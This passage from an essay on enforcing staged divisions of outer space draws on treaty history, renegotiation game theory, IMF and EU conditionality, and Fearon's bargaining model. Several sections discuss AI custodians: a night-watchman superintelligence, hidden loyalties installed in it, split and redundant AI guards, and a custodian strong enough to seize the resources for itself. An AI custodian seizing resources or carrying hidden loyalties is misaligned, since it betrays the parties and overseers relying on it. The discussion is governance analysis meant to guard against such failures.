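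Another explanation is that the staging itself was at fault. Each side had to make hard-to-reverse concessions without knowing what it would eventually get in return. The PLO recognised Israel without a promise of a state, while Israel handed over territory and accepted an armed Palestinian police force without a promise that the conflict would end. Both had reason to save their remaining concessions for the final talks, and the long interim period gave opponents time to act. Defenders of staging reply that the two sides could not have agreed on Jerusalem or refugees in 1993, so the alternative was no agreement.

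One case can't show which explanation is right, and several may be. The comparison with Intelsat doesn't isolate the effect of staging either, because Intelsat's members were mostly allies building something new, while Israelis and Palestinians were enemies with claims to the same land. But the explanation that the staging was at fault points to the same weakness as in the inheritance example, which is that neither side could tell how much it would gain from restraint.

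### What happens if later talks fail

The Oslo agreements had no rule for what would follow if the five years passed without a settlement. Arafat threatened to declare a state in May 1999 but put it off, and the interim arrangements largely stayed in place. By 2000 these left about 60% of the West Bank under full Israeli control. Intelsat's agreement did have a rule, under which the interim terms remained in force until permanent ones replaced them. This favoured the United States, whose negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The three-year delay prolonged the US majority.

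Any agreement that postpones a question has a fallback if later talks fail, whether or not the parties choose it, and that fallback influences the later bargain. Suppose two powers must divide a tranche of 100 units. If failed talks would lead to a scramble, the stronger expects to seize 50 units and the weaker 10, with the other 40 lost in the fighting. If they settle by splitting those 40 units equally, each gets 20 on top of what it would have seized, so the stronger gets 70 and the weaker 30. If failed talks would instead leave the tranche closed and both powers with nothing, the same method gives them 50 each.

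This is the basis of a serious objection to postponement. Choosing a fallback is nearly the same as choosing the shares, so powers that can't agree on shares today may not agree on a fallback either. If they leave out the fallback, they have in effect chosen the scramble, and with it 30 units for the weaker power. A major power might also reject any fallback that left it worse off than it expected to be with no agreement.

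Postponement can still be useful despite the objection, because the two powers may need to settle much less at first than a complete agreement would contain. They can set rough shares as the fallback and leave for later anything that might improve on them, such as exchanges of territory or rules on use. If the fallback is an equal split, neither power has to accept less than 50 units in the later talks, and they will change the split only if both gain. When avoiding a war would save a great deal, both would also prefer any of a wide range of fallbacks to having none.

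Forethought suggests that new laws and institutions should lapse after a period such as 20 years unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. If a whole agreement dividing space lapsed in this way, the parties would scramble for territory, and a power that expected to win could refuse to renew the agreement. The parties could avoid this by letting only the rules on use expire, while the formula for shares and the penalties for a breach stayed in force until everyone agreed to replace them.

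Bienz and Hirsch, citing Aghion and co-authors, report that the prospect of renegotiation need not discourage anyone from investing beforehand if the first contract specifies a fallback in case talks fail and gives one side all the bargaining power in those talks. Rival powers are unlikely to agree to give one side all the bargaining power. But one of them may end up with most of it anyway, and the other could then count on little more than the fallback in the first agreement.

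## Who holds the remainder, and would they really refuse to release it?

The brother and sister could rely on a bank to keep both of them out of the account and to pay only with both signatures. Parties dividing space have no bank, so they need a custodian who can keep them away from the unreleased resources and would actually refuse a party that broke the agreement. But a custodian strong enough to keep everyone out may also be strong enough to take all the resources for itself.

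### What keeps the parties out

A single trustee could guard the remainder by force, like the peacekeeping AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which would also prevent anyone from building a rival AI able to resist it. But parties that had such a central enforcer could order it to protect everyone's shares, so withholding later tranches would add little. A trustee with a narrower job would have less power. If every ship had to leave from a few launch sites near Earth, a trustee that controlled those sites could close off distant galaxies without being able to police them. This would stop working once the recipients of early tranches could launch ships from their own territory.

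A council in which each party has a veto is closer to the siblings' account, which needs two signatures. The parties would need a physical equivalent, such as launch sites that work only when every party's staff unlock them. The council is not a central enforcer, because no member could overpower the rest. But the lock is useless if someone can build a launch site elsewhere.

Sovereign states often choose unanimity. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model an organisation that cannot force its members to comply, and find that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. A state has less reason to ignore a decision it supported than one it opposed. But giving each party a veto over the custodian's decisions would bring back the danger of deadlock. A party could block an honest rival's tranche until someone paid it to relent,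 or veto its own penalty.

A majority of the parties could control the lock instead, so that no single party could obstruct the others. *Lit review of some international organisations* cites a trade-off that Posner and Sykes described in 2014. Requiring more states to agree makes it harder to decide anything, but reduces the danger that some will exploit the rest. An outvoted party stays out of the remainder only if the majority is strong enough to stop it, and a majority that strong has become a central enforcer.

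An automated system could release each tranche after checking that the recipient had met fixed conditions. Software alone can't keep anyone out, so the system would have to control launchers or weapons, and with enough weapons it would be another night watchman. If it worked as designed, nobody could bribe or persuade it to break its rules. But someone has to be able to correct those rules. The night-watchman proposal would allow changes by consensus among the major powers. A cheat and its victims could then agree to change the rule that excluded the cheat, so automation would not make the penalty any firmer than the parties wanted.

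The parties could also do without a custodian and promise not to take anything before its release date. Existing space law works roughly like this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the backbone of that law according to Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* (2025), forbids states to claim territory in space but appoints nobody to guard it. Sandler adds that international cooperation has withered since the original Space Race. Under such a promise, only distance, cost and the fear of retaliation would stop a party from taking resources early, and the temptation would be large. Forethought suggests that whoever grabbed the solar system's unowned resources might gain a billion times the energy Earth gets from sunlight, and could outgrow everyone else without fighting.

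### Why the victims might forgive

Suppose the sister steals £1,000 from her brother's desk on the first day. If he never signs again, he gives up his own four remaining payments, which are worth about £3,095 to him. She can apologise and point out that refusing would cost him three times as much as the theft did. Unless he expects her to steal again, he is better off signing. If she foresees this, his threat does not deter her.

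Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) studies this problem. An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would not agree to cancel its punishments once they fall due. Under the weaker of the paper's two definitions, an agreement fails if it ever prescribes one course of action when both parties would prefer another that it prescribes in different circumstances. An agreement whose punishment hurts both parties therefore fails, because both would rather resume cooperating.

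Their example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 2 each per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, he earns 3 and the other loses 1. If they ended cooperation for good after a single offence, each would earn 2 less per round, so both would prefer to overlook the offence.

A punishment that benefits the victim avoids this difficulty. The offender has to cooperate for a while as the victim cheats him, and then both return to normal. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of this is enough. Cheating gains the offender 1, but in the next round he earns 3 less than usual, a loss worth 2.7 after discounting. He submits because he cannot return to earning 2 a round until he does. The victim earns 3 in that round instead of 2, so she has no reason to let him off.

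In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in the proof of one of Farrell and Maskin's general theorems and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The example doesn't depend on that proof, and Farrell and Maskin report that van Damme had established the result for the prisoner's dilemma separately.

Very unequal agreements are harder to protect in this way. Farrell and Maskin also consider two firms that together earn the most by keeping prices high, but can undercut each other. The firms can credibly keep prices high only if each receives at least about 32% of the joint profit. A firm with a smaller share can gain a lot by undercutting, and its rival can prevent that only by charging so little that the rival hurts itself. Similarly, a party with a very small share of space would gain a lot by breaching the agreement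 because it would have little to forfeit.

Some economists doubt that people would forgive so easily. Farrell and Maskin describe a 1988 model by de Marzo in which either player can insist on the original terms at any time. A pardon then lasts only until someone objects to it, and in many two-player games, patient players can cooperate as well as if pardons were impossible. But this works only if the players still treat the original agreement as binding after someone has broken it. Aid donors often pay even when recipients have missed the conditions, which is a reason to doubt that people would do so.

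### Who gets the forfeited share

Suppose A, B and C are equal parties due to share a remainder of 60 units, so each expects 20. C breaks the agreement. Whether A and B will exclude C depends on what happens to C's share. The last column of the table shows what A and B would each gain by excluding C if C had kept the agreement.

| What happens to the remainder | A and B each receive | What C must pay for a pardon | Gain from a false accusation |
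|---|---|---|---|
| All of it stays closed | 0 | nothing | –20 |
| Only C's share stays closed | 20 | almost nothing | 0 |
| A and B get half of C's share, outsiders get the rest | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| A and B get all of C's share | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If the whole remainder is withheld to punish C, A and B lose 20 units each. If only C's share is withheld, A and B lose nothing, but C can offer each of them one of its 20 units in return for a pardon, and all three would gain. If A and B divide C's share between them, each gets 30 units instead of 20. C would then have to give each of them 10 units for a pardon, which is its whole share.

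Redistribution therefore makes the refusal credible, but only up to the amount that goes to the parties who can grant a pardon. If half of C's share went to a fund for future generations, C could get a pardon by giving A and B 10 units and keep the other 10. To prevent this, the fund's managers would also need a veto over pardons.

The voting rule matters too. Suppose any two of the three parties can pardon C, and C may vote. C can then offer A 11 units for A's vote. A ends up with 31, more than the 30 it would get by excluding C. C keeps 9, and B gets only its original 20. Farrell and Maskin, whose results cover two players, warn that with three or more, a smaller group might renegotiate without the others. To guard against this, the penalty should apply automatically once judges find a breach, and lifting it should require the consent of both A and B.

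Even with this rule, A and B may forgive C if excluding it would do them too much harm. Once excluded, C has little to gain from peace. If it would respond with an attack that made A and B lose more than 10 units each, they would do better to let it back in. Miller and Watson, who model the renegotiation itself, find that how much the parties can achieve together depends critically on their relative bargaining power. A party that can do great damage may be able to bargain its penalty down to very little.

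### False accusations

The 10 units that make A and B willing to exclude a guilty party also reward them for excluding an innocent one. If a majority decides who is guilty, any two parties can profit by convicting the third. This is unfair, and it also weakens the deterrent. If C believes there is a 60% chance that A and B will exclude it whatever it does, its honest share is worth only 8 units on average, so C gains by seizing anything larger.

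Employers create a similar problem when they pay bonuses for work whose quality no court can measure. An employer who keeps whatever she doesn't pay has a reason to call good work bad. Lang (2023) cites several studies, going back to 1984, which conclude that such contracts need payments to a third party. The employer then pays the same total whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying. In a division, this would mean giving C's forfeited share to somebody other than the parties who judged that C had forfeited it.

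An agreement can still reward A and B for refusing a pardon if it has other people decide guilt. Judges with no claim on the forfeited share could decide whether C was guilty. A and B would receive the share and could veto a pardon, but would have no vote on the verdict.

A and B could still fabricate evidence, but requiring a deposit from accusers would discourage this. Suppose a false accusation has a one-in-five chance of winning the accuser 10 units, and the accuser loses its deposit if it fails. Any deposit above 2.5 units then makes lying unprofitable on average. With a deposit just above that, an honest accuser with an 80% chance of proving its case still expects to gain about 7.5 units.

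### When the custodian breaks the agreement

A trustee that controls the whole remainder has more to gain by cheating than any of the parties does. Rewarding it for honesty would not solve this, because a trustee able to keep all 60 units would want at least 60 units in return for releasing them. The parties therefore need a trustee that doesn't want the resources or one that is too weak to keep them for itself.

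The night-watchman proposal mainly takes the first approach. The major powers would agree in writing on the AI's duties, then watch its development closely enough to be sure nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. The author hopes for conditions about half as good, in which the powers mostly trust the process. The post also suggests dividing the job among several systems, so that one decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within the rules, and a third carries it out.

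If the United States and China could not trust the same system, each could build its own to oversee the other's side. The author doesn't say how the two would settle a disagreement. A simple answer for guarding a remainder is to keep the resources closed until both systems agree. This protects the remainder from seizure, but it gives each side a veto over the other's tranches.

AI guards could also fail by accident. Forethought, which proposes placing one on every probe, notes that identical guards would share any bug, while using varied designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The parties can reduce both risks by having several systems guard the same lock. If three independently designed systems each have a 1% chance of wrongly trying to open it, and two are needed to do so, the chance of a wrongful release is about 0.03%.

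A custodian can also abuse its position without taking anything for itself. Just before a release, it might add a condition, for example that C must change its internal laws to receive its 20 units. C would make a concession worth 15 units to it rather than lose all 20. But if C expects such a demand, it has only 5 units to lose by breaching the agreement, so the demand weakens the agreement the custodian is supposed to protect.

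Favouritism does similar damage, since a party that expects its friends on the council to excuse it has little to fear. Rich parties would find it easier to make such friends. In the discussion under *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, one commenter argues that people who own more use their wealth to take from those who own less, often legally, by paying for the laws they want. A party that had grown rich from the early tranches could influence the custodian in the same way.

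### Would later rulers honour the shares?

People who come to power long after the first agreement may refuse to recognise it. For example, if 20 billion galaxies sold for the value of the world's total assets, roughly $500 trillion, each would cost about $25,000. If they sold for less than 1% of that, or under $250 each, whoever was in power a thousand years later would probably declare the sale manifestly unfair, and could cancel it or shoot down the owners' probes. The 1% threshold is a guess, but the reasoning applies to any early division that later generations might see as a giveaway.

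*Carving up the future* describes a division that was just as hasty. Within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them, though they had no maps and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. England, France and the Netherlands later founded colonies on the Spanish side, and Spain and Portugal themselves agreed to abandon the line in 1750. It still had lasting effects, such as Brazilians speaking Portuguese.

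Unreleased shares are the easiest for new rulers to cancel, because rulers who control the lock can simply leave it closed, while taking back a settled galaxy might require a war. The possibility of cancellation weakens the agreement long before anyone cancels anything. In the two-party model, with a discount factor of 0.9, the parties could safely release up to 44% of the remainder at each stage. If they also believed there was a 20% chance, before each release, that new rulers would cancel everything still to come, the limit would fall to 31%.

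Later rulers may have reasons to keep promises they didn't make. Governments usually honour their predecessors' debts because they want to go on borrowing, although the Soviet government repudiated the tsar's debts in 1918. Rulers whose own shares came from the first agreement would also put those shares in doubt by cancelling someone else's. A party is less protected if it has become weak or if the new rulers hold nothing under the agreement. An early division is therefore easier to enforce if it benefits many groups and looks fair to people who had no part in it.

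The parties could also leave some of the remainder unpromised. Rulers who considered the early shares unfair could then compensate the losers without taking anything from parties that had kept the agreement. Leaving more unpromised would make this easier, but each party would then have less to lose by breaking the agreement.

### Safeguards against a wrong decision

Fixed criteria leave a custodian less room to invent conditions or favour its friends, but they can be badly chosen. In discussing its AI guards, Forethought warns that people will find ways round a code that is too minimal, and that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral and social progress. One compromise would be to let the parties add conditions later, but only with the consent of everyone whose tranches would depend on them.

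Independent judges would still have to settle unclear cases. The night-watchman proposal suggests a panel of people, or an AI that works out what a chosen panel would decide. It also suggests that the AI could work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength, but this would give the strongest parties the mildest penalties. A commenter on the proposal doubts that powerful states would accept impartial judges, because they have rarely done so even when suitable people were available. Conditional staging reduces this problem somewhat, because the penalty works even if a state disobeys the verdict, as long as the lock stays closed.

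Because judges will sometimes be wrong, a stricter standard of proof can deter more breaches than a looser one. Suppose that under the stricter standard they convict 80% of guilty parties and 10% of innocent ones. A party with 20 units at stake then expects to keep 18 if it is honest and 4 if it cheats, so cheating reduces what it expects to keep by 14. If the judges accept weaker evidence and convict 95% of the guilty but 40% of the innocent, the party expects to keep 12 units if it is honest and 1 if it cheats. Cheating now reduces what it expects to keep by only 11, even though cheaters are more likely to be convicted.

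For minor or disputed breaches, the parties could agree on a partial forfeit. If C loses only 5 of its 20 units, A and B gain only 2.5 each from a false accusation, and C still has 15 units to lose by a further breach. C is also less likely to fight over 5 units than over 20. The disputed units can stay locked while the judges consider the case, so nobody profits from an accusation before the verdict. If all 20 units were in dispute and the discount factor were 0.9, an innocent C would lose about 2 units' worth of value from a one-stage delay, and the accuser's deposit could compensate it.

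However, small forfeits deter only small breaches. If judges convict 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, a forfeit of 5 units deters only a party that would gain less than 3.5 units by cheating. A party that could seize more would still expect to gain by cheating.

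## What has withholding payments achieved in practice?

International lenders and aid donors often face the choice that A and B faced when C broke the agreement. They promise a government money in stages, and when it fails to do its part, they must either refuse the next payment or overlook the failure. Over several decades, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), national aid agencies and the European Union have often paid anyway. Even when they have refused, the loss of money has seldom persuaded a government to give up something it needs to stay in power.

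A government that carries out a reform may have wanted it all along, so a useful study needs a way to tell how much difference the money made.

### IMF loans

The IMF lends to countries in economic trouble in return for changes in policy, such as smaller budget deficits. As Reinsberg and Stubbs (2021) explain in *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed*, a programme usually lasts one to three years, and the Fund reviews the country's progress every three to six months before paying the next instalment. Of 763 programmes between 1980 and 2015, 512 (67%) broke off because the government had not met the conditions, and 291 (38%) never resumed.

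These counts show that the Fund does withhold money, but not how often it overlooks a failure. The Fund can waive or rewrite a missed condition and then pay out in full, even though some of the promised reforms never happened. In December 2025 its board approved a payment of $1.2 billion to Pakistan. *Weak foundations* (2025), an editorial in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, cites a media report that this required waivers because Pakistan had missed targets for tax collection, welfare payments and the budget surplus.

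Even occasional waivers can make the threat ineffective. Suppose a government has $900 million of instalments still to come, and an unpopular reform would hurt it as much as losing $500 million. If the lender always withholds the money when a reform is missed, the government carries out the reform. If the government expects a waiver half the time, skipping the reform costs it only $450 million on average, so it skips the reform. Governments with powerful allies can expect more leniency. Stone (2004) found in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* that the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly on African countries with influence over rich patrons.

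Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues' (2003) *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, an IMF working paper, tries to separate a government's own willingness from the IMF's influence. It tests whether the borrower's politics or the IMF's choices better explain a programme's success, measured by interruptions, compliance with the conditions and the share of the promised money that the IMF paid out. Politics mattered most, with programmes doing worse where special interests were strong or governments unstable. The number and type of conditions and the IMF's effort made no material difference. This comparison could miss a real effect if the IMF works hardest on the governments it trusts least.

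Other researchers put more of the blame on the conditions. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2022) finds that programmes with more market-liberalising reforms are more likely to be interrupted. *Understanding (non-)compliance with International Monetary Fund policy conditionality*, by Reinsberg and colleagues, argues that some programmes may be impossible to implement as designed. If this is right, many interruptions punish governments for missing conditions they could not have met, and no threat would have changed the outcome.

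Financial markets add to the penalty. The Conversation's version of Reinsberg and Stubbs's article reports that a permanent interruption raised governments' borrowing costs by about 3% in a sample of 30 emerging economies. The country then has few lenders left except the Fund, so it returns to ask for a new programme. This makes the penalty a strange deterrent, because the borrower depends on the Fund more than ever but has learned that breaking one agreement does not rule out another.

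Dreher (2004), in *IMF and Economic Growth*, tries to distinguish the effects on growth of entering an IMF programme, receiving the money and meeting the conditions, while allowing for the fact that countries turn to the IMF when they are already in trouble. Programmes still appeared to reduce growth, with weak evidence that complying with the conditions lessened the harm. A government that doubts the reforms will help has less reason to make them to get the next instalment.

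The IMF's own reviews are less sharply critical. In 2019 its executive directors noted that most programmes in which public debt rose far above its forecast had gone off track. In April 2026 the IMF was still collecting public comments for the next review, the first since the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026), researchers and campaigners at a meeting that month questioned whether the IMF was learning from the evidence.

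### Why aid donors pay anyway

Villanger (2003) cites five works, published between 1989 and 2000, as evidence that attaching conditions to aid fails. One of them, by Dollar and Svensson, examined 220 reform programmes backed by the World Bank. Political facts about the recipient, such as whether voters had elected its government, predicted success fairly well. Once Dollar and Svensson allowed for the Bank putting more work into difficult cases, nothing under the Bank's control seemed to affect success. In the best-known example, which comes from another of the five works, by Collier, Kenya promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform in return for aid four times over about 15 years.

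Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, traces much of the problem to how donors budget. They normally commit a sum to each country in advance and make payment conditional on reform. When the country doesn't reform, the money has no other use, and an agency that leaves its budget unspent may get a smaller one next year. Donors who care about poor people also dislike making them suffer for their government's failures, and companies that stand to profit from a project may press for payment too. The recipient can predict all this. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, adds that the taxpayers who fund aid live in a different country from its intended beneficiaries, so nobody who sees the results can vote out those responsible.

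Svensson's remedy is to commit the money to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. Suppose an agency has set aside $100 million for each of two countries. It believes a dollar does 50 cents' worth of good in a country that has not reformed and 80 cents' worth in one that has. If the first country misses its targets and the agency can't spend the money elsewhere, refusing to pay means losing $50 million worth of good, so the agency pays. If it has instead set aside $200 million for the two together, and the second country has reformed, it can give the first country's $100 million to the second and do $80 million worth of good. Refusing to pay the first country now serves the agency's aims, just as excluding C served A and B once they could keep C's share.

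Comparing the countries also helps the donor judge excuses. If a drought hits both and only one misses its targets, the drought is a poor explanation. But the remedy does little if both countries fail, because the agency then faces its original problem again. With only two recipients, each also gains from the other's failure. In a division of space, that would give each party another reason to accuse the other falsely.

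The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency announced in 2002, offers a partial test. It selects poor countries by published indicators. A country has to score above the median for its income group on most of them, so candidates compete with each other. *Does conditionality work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2012) compares how corruption scores changed after the announcement in countries that could hope to qualify and in countries that could not, which removes any trend common to both. The candidates improved soon after the announcement. The effect then faded, apparently because countries became less sure when the money would come and how much they would get.

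This is better evidence than most that a reward can cause reform, and it fits the earlier point that vague promises of a later share are a weak deterrent. It does not test Svensson's full proposal, because the agency doesn't divide one fixed sum among a named group.

### Joining the European Union

Membership of the EU is a far larger reward than any loan. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004 after adopting most of the EU's existing law. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that the prospect of membership was the main reason they adopted it. In the early 1990s, when these governments were free to copy the EU rules they liked, they did so slowly and unevenly. The evidence is mainly that adoption sped up across nearly every area of policy once the EU had made the rules a condition of entry and begun preparing the countries for it. Such a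 broad and sudden change is hard to explain just by governments getting better at passing laws, though that may have contributed.

The prospect of membership worked less well on rulers who would have lost power by meeting the conditions. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, ignored repeated warnings about his treatment of opponents, and he didn't change course after EU leaders left the country out of the first round of negotiations in 1997. His opponents took office after the 1998 election and reformed quickly enough for Slovakia to join with the others in 2004.

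Entry is the last reward in this arrangement, but compliance with ordinary EU law did not collapse after it. In *After Conditionality* (2008), Sedelmeier found that in their first four years the new members had a better record than almost all the old ones, judging by the cases that the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought against them. Börzel and Sedelmeier's *Larger and More Law Abiding?* (2017) also found that enlargement had not made compliance worse. Such figures count only the violations that the Commission notices and pursues. Falkner and Treib (2008) studied EU social legislation in four new members and found that much of it had been passed into law but was mostly not applied.

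The record is good partly because the EU's Court of Justice can still fine a member, and partly because repealing a law that already works takes effort. The penalties for undermining democracy or the independence of the courts were much weaker. The EU can suspend a member's vote only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's basic values. The European Parliament started such a case against Hungary in 2018, and according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026), EU ministers had still neither closed it nor moved to sanctions in October 2026.

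### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania after they joined

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in January 2007 with their court reforms unfinished. The Commission kept reporting on their progress against six benchmarks for Bulgaria and four for Romania. For the first three years it could also let other members stop recognising the two countries' court judgments, but it never did. Its firmest action was to freeze several hundred million euros of aid to Bulgaria in 2008 over fraud and mismanagement. Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of that aid.

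Other EU members also withheld entry to the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. The Netherlands in particular cited the monitoring reports when it opposed entry for Bulgaria and Romania. The Commission ended the monitoring in September 2023, nearly 17 years after it began, and the last land border checks ended in January 2025.

Under the same monitoring, Romanian prosecutors sent a former prime minister and many other senior politicians to prison, while Bulgaria convicted very few. The monitoring can't explain that difference by itself. Romania had built up a strong anti-corruption prosecutor's office before it joined the EU, when membership was still at stake, and the office survived. Even so, in 2017 a Romanian government tried to weaken the law against official misconduct and backed down only after mass protests.

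The EU now pays for similar reforms directly. The European Commission's *Commission greenlights Romania's fourth payment request for €2.62 billion under NextGenerationEU* lists more efficient courts and a stronger fight against corruption among the measures the payment supports.

### The money withheld from Hungary

In the most detailed recent case, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, suspended €6.3 billion of regional development money for Hungary in December 2022 because it feared that corruption would misdirect the money. eucrim's *Council Adopted Historic Decision on Budget Protection vis-à-vis Hungary* reports that the Commission had proposed withholding €7.5 billion. The €6.3 billion was 55% of the commitments under three programmes. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council could adopt on Thursday 15 December decision*, Hungary would lose nothing if it fully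 remedied the problems within two years.

The EU's post-pandemic recovery fund had separate conditions. Hungary had to meet 27 "super milestones", four of them on judicial independence, before it could claim any payment (Amnesty International Hungary, 2025).

The Council's decision was part of a bargain. Viktor Orbán's government had been blocking aid to Ukraine and a global minimum tax on companies. Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, writes in *Breakthrough in the rule of law conditionality procedure against Hungary* that Hungary dropped both vetoes, and in return the other governments approved its recovery plan.

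A year later, after Hungary passed reforms to its courts, the Commission released about €10.2 billion of other regional money, shortly before a meeting at which EU leaders needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine. The European Parliament called the release political opportunism and challenged it in court. According to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*, the Commission argued that it had to pay because Hungary had formally completed the agreed steps.

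In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended annulling the release. She argued in *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) that the Commission may not pay until the required laws are in force and working in practice. Her opinion does not bind the judges. A law professor quoted by Adevărul says that if they agreed with her and Hungary refused to repay, the Commission could deduct the sum from later payments. If the custodian released a tranche by mistake, the parties to a division could likewise deduct it from later tranches.

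Orbán's government never satisfied the main anti-corruption conditions. It asked for partial relief in December 2024, but the Commission kept the measures in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. By 2026 Hungary could recover only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion.

Voters removed Orbán in April 2026. Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026) reports that his successor, Péter Magyar, had campaigned on a promise to unlock the money, and by the end of May had agreed with the Commission to release €16.4 billion. This was about 7% of Hungary's annual economic output. Hungary had until 31 August to meet the conditions for the recovery money. The new government says it amended more than 100 pieces of legislation within a few months, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros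 in EU funds* (2026).

The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* reports that, in the Commission's assessment that November, Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones for the recovery money. It had only partly met the remaining one, a report on how well its tax rules work, so the Commission may deduct a proportionate sum. A committee of finance officials still had to give its opinion, but Infostart's *Többezer milliárd forintot fizet ki Magyarországnak még idén Brüsszel* (2026) predicted that the money would arrive by 31 December.

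| Money | Main condition | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €10.2 billion, regional | Judicial reforms | Available since December 2023, challenged in court |
| €6.3 billion, regional | Measures against corruption | €4.2 billion released in October 2026, the rest lost or moved elsewhere |
| €10 billion, recovery fund | 127 milestones | 126 met, payment expected by the end of the year |
| About €2.2 billion, regional | Academic freedom | Still blocked in October 2026 |

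Reports differ on whether Hungary received any recovery money before this. Liboreiro (2023), in *Hungary set to receive €920 million in EU recovery funds*, described an advance without conditions, while Bonini (2026) wrote in July that Hungary had not received a single euro.

Orbán's and Magyar's governments therefore faced similar demands with billions of euros at stake. Orbán's passed the judicial reforms and little else for more than three years, while Magyar's did nearly everything within months. This suggests that the government's own aims mattered more than the money. Orbán would have had to give outside bodies more power to investigate his administration, whereas Magyar had promised to do so. But the withheld money may also have helped Magyar win, since he could offer voters its return. Many other things affected the election, so nobody can say how many votes this gained him. The deadline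 probably also made his government move faster.

It is still uncertain whether the new laws will change much. In *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026), Freund reports that he and two other members of the European Parliament visited Budapest and found the conditions largely met, but that it remains to be seen how the laws work in practice. Poland is a reason for caution, because the Commission released its blocked funds in 2024 on the basis of a new government's action plan, and much of that plan then stalled. The government lacked the votes to change the constitution, and the president vetoed its laws.

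### When refusing to pay made a difference

Withholding payments achieved the most when the reward was large compared with what the government had to give up. EU membership was worth a great deal to every candidate country, but Mečiar valued staying in power more. Orbán seems to have valued power more than billions of euros. Threats to withhold resources under a division agreement will therefore probably fail against rulers who would lose office by complying, even if the next payment is large.

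Clear conditions also helped, but only when they described results. In 2023 Hungary could claim its money by pointing to completed steps, while critics said its courts were still not independent. Conditions that no government can meet are also useless, and some IMF programmes may be examples of this.

Payers were less willing to withhold money when doing so hurt their own interests. Aid agencies that must spend their budgets tend to pay. The EU was firmer with Hungary, but its member governments made concessions when they needed Hungary's vote. The recovery fund's closing date put pressure on Hungary, which would have permanently lost any money still withheld after that date.

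A recipient with other sources of money can also hold out longer. In 2024 Hungary borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks. This was much less than the EU was withholding, but a larger lender could have replaced all of the EU's money. IMF borrowers seldom have other lenders to turn to, which is one reason they keep returning to the IMF.

The Hungarian case also suggests that a later government should be able to get a penalty lifted. Most of the withheld money was still available when a more willing government took office, and that government could recover it by reforming. Had the EU excluded Hungary for good in 2022, Magyar could not have promised voters that he would recover the money. A penalty that can be lifted later deters the present government less, but over a thousand years of a division agreement, many governments would probably want to repair their predecessors' breaches.

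### How a division of space would differ

The IMF, the donors and the EU all control the money they withhold. When the Commission refuses to pay Hungary, the money stays in the EU's accounts, and Hungary cannot take it. A custodian of unreleased galaxies, however, would have to guard them from being seized.

These payers are also far stronger than most of the governments they pay. Hungary produces little more than 1% of the EU's output, yet its veto still let it bargain over its own penalty. The United States and China, or two civilisations of similar size, could threaten each other with far worse than a blocked vote, so they would be under much more pressure to forgive a breach.

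The EU's payments also depend on courts and treaties that nearly everyone involved expects to last. The European Parliament could sue the Commission for paying too early, and Hungary has two months to answer the Commission's finding about the missed milestone. Without such institutions, a disputed verdict might end the agreement.

A division agreement would be easier to comply with in one respect, because it would mostly require the parties to refrain from certain actions. The IMF and the EU ask governments to do difficult things, such as raising more tax or rebuilding a court system, and a government can fail at these despite trying. A government doesn't need a parliamentary majority to stay out of its neighbour's galaxy, although it does need to control its own settlers, who may be very far away.

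But the temptation to break the agreement would be greater too. By refusing to reform, Orbán kept his hold on Hungary's institutions for a few more years but lost some of the money. A strong enough party could seize the resources that the custodian was withholding.

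## Does each tranche make its owner strong enough to take the rest?

In the family example, stealing £1,000 does not help the sister rob the bank. A tranche of space would be more dangerous, because its owner could turn the matter and energy in it into factories, ships and weapons. Each release might make the parties better able to seize the rest. It might also make them too rich to care about later releases, so the threat of withholding those would no longer deter them.

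### Bargaining over the sources of power

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that divide territory over many periods. In each period the first state proposes a new division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states, and the winner keeps all the territory for good. The more territory a state held in the previous period, the better its chance of winning.

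Fearon proves that the second state won't fight at once, even though any concession leaves it weaker next time. He assumes that the states can divide territory as finely as they like, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that a small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength. The first state asks for just enough to leave the second indifferent between accepting and fighting, and does the same in the next period.

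Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that a war would cost the second state as much as the whole territory yields in one period. The first state can then take 1% of the territory every period without provoking a war. If it starts with half, it owns everything after 50 periods. If territory had no effect on strength, the first state could take 10% immediately but nothing more. The second state therefore gives up less at first when territory adds to strength, but it eventually loses everything.

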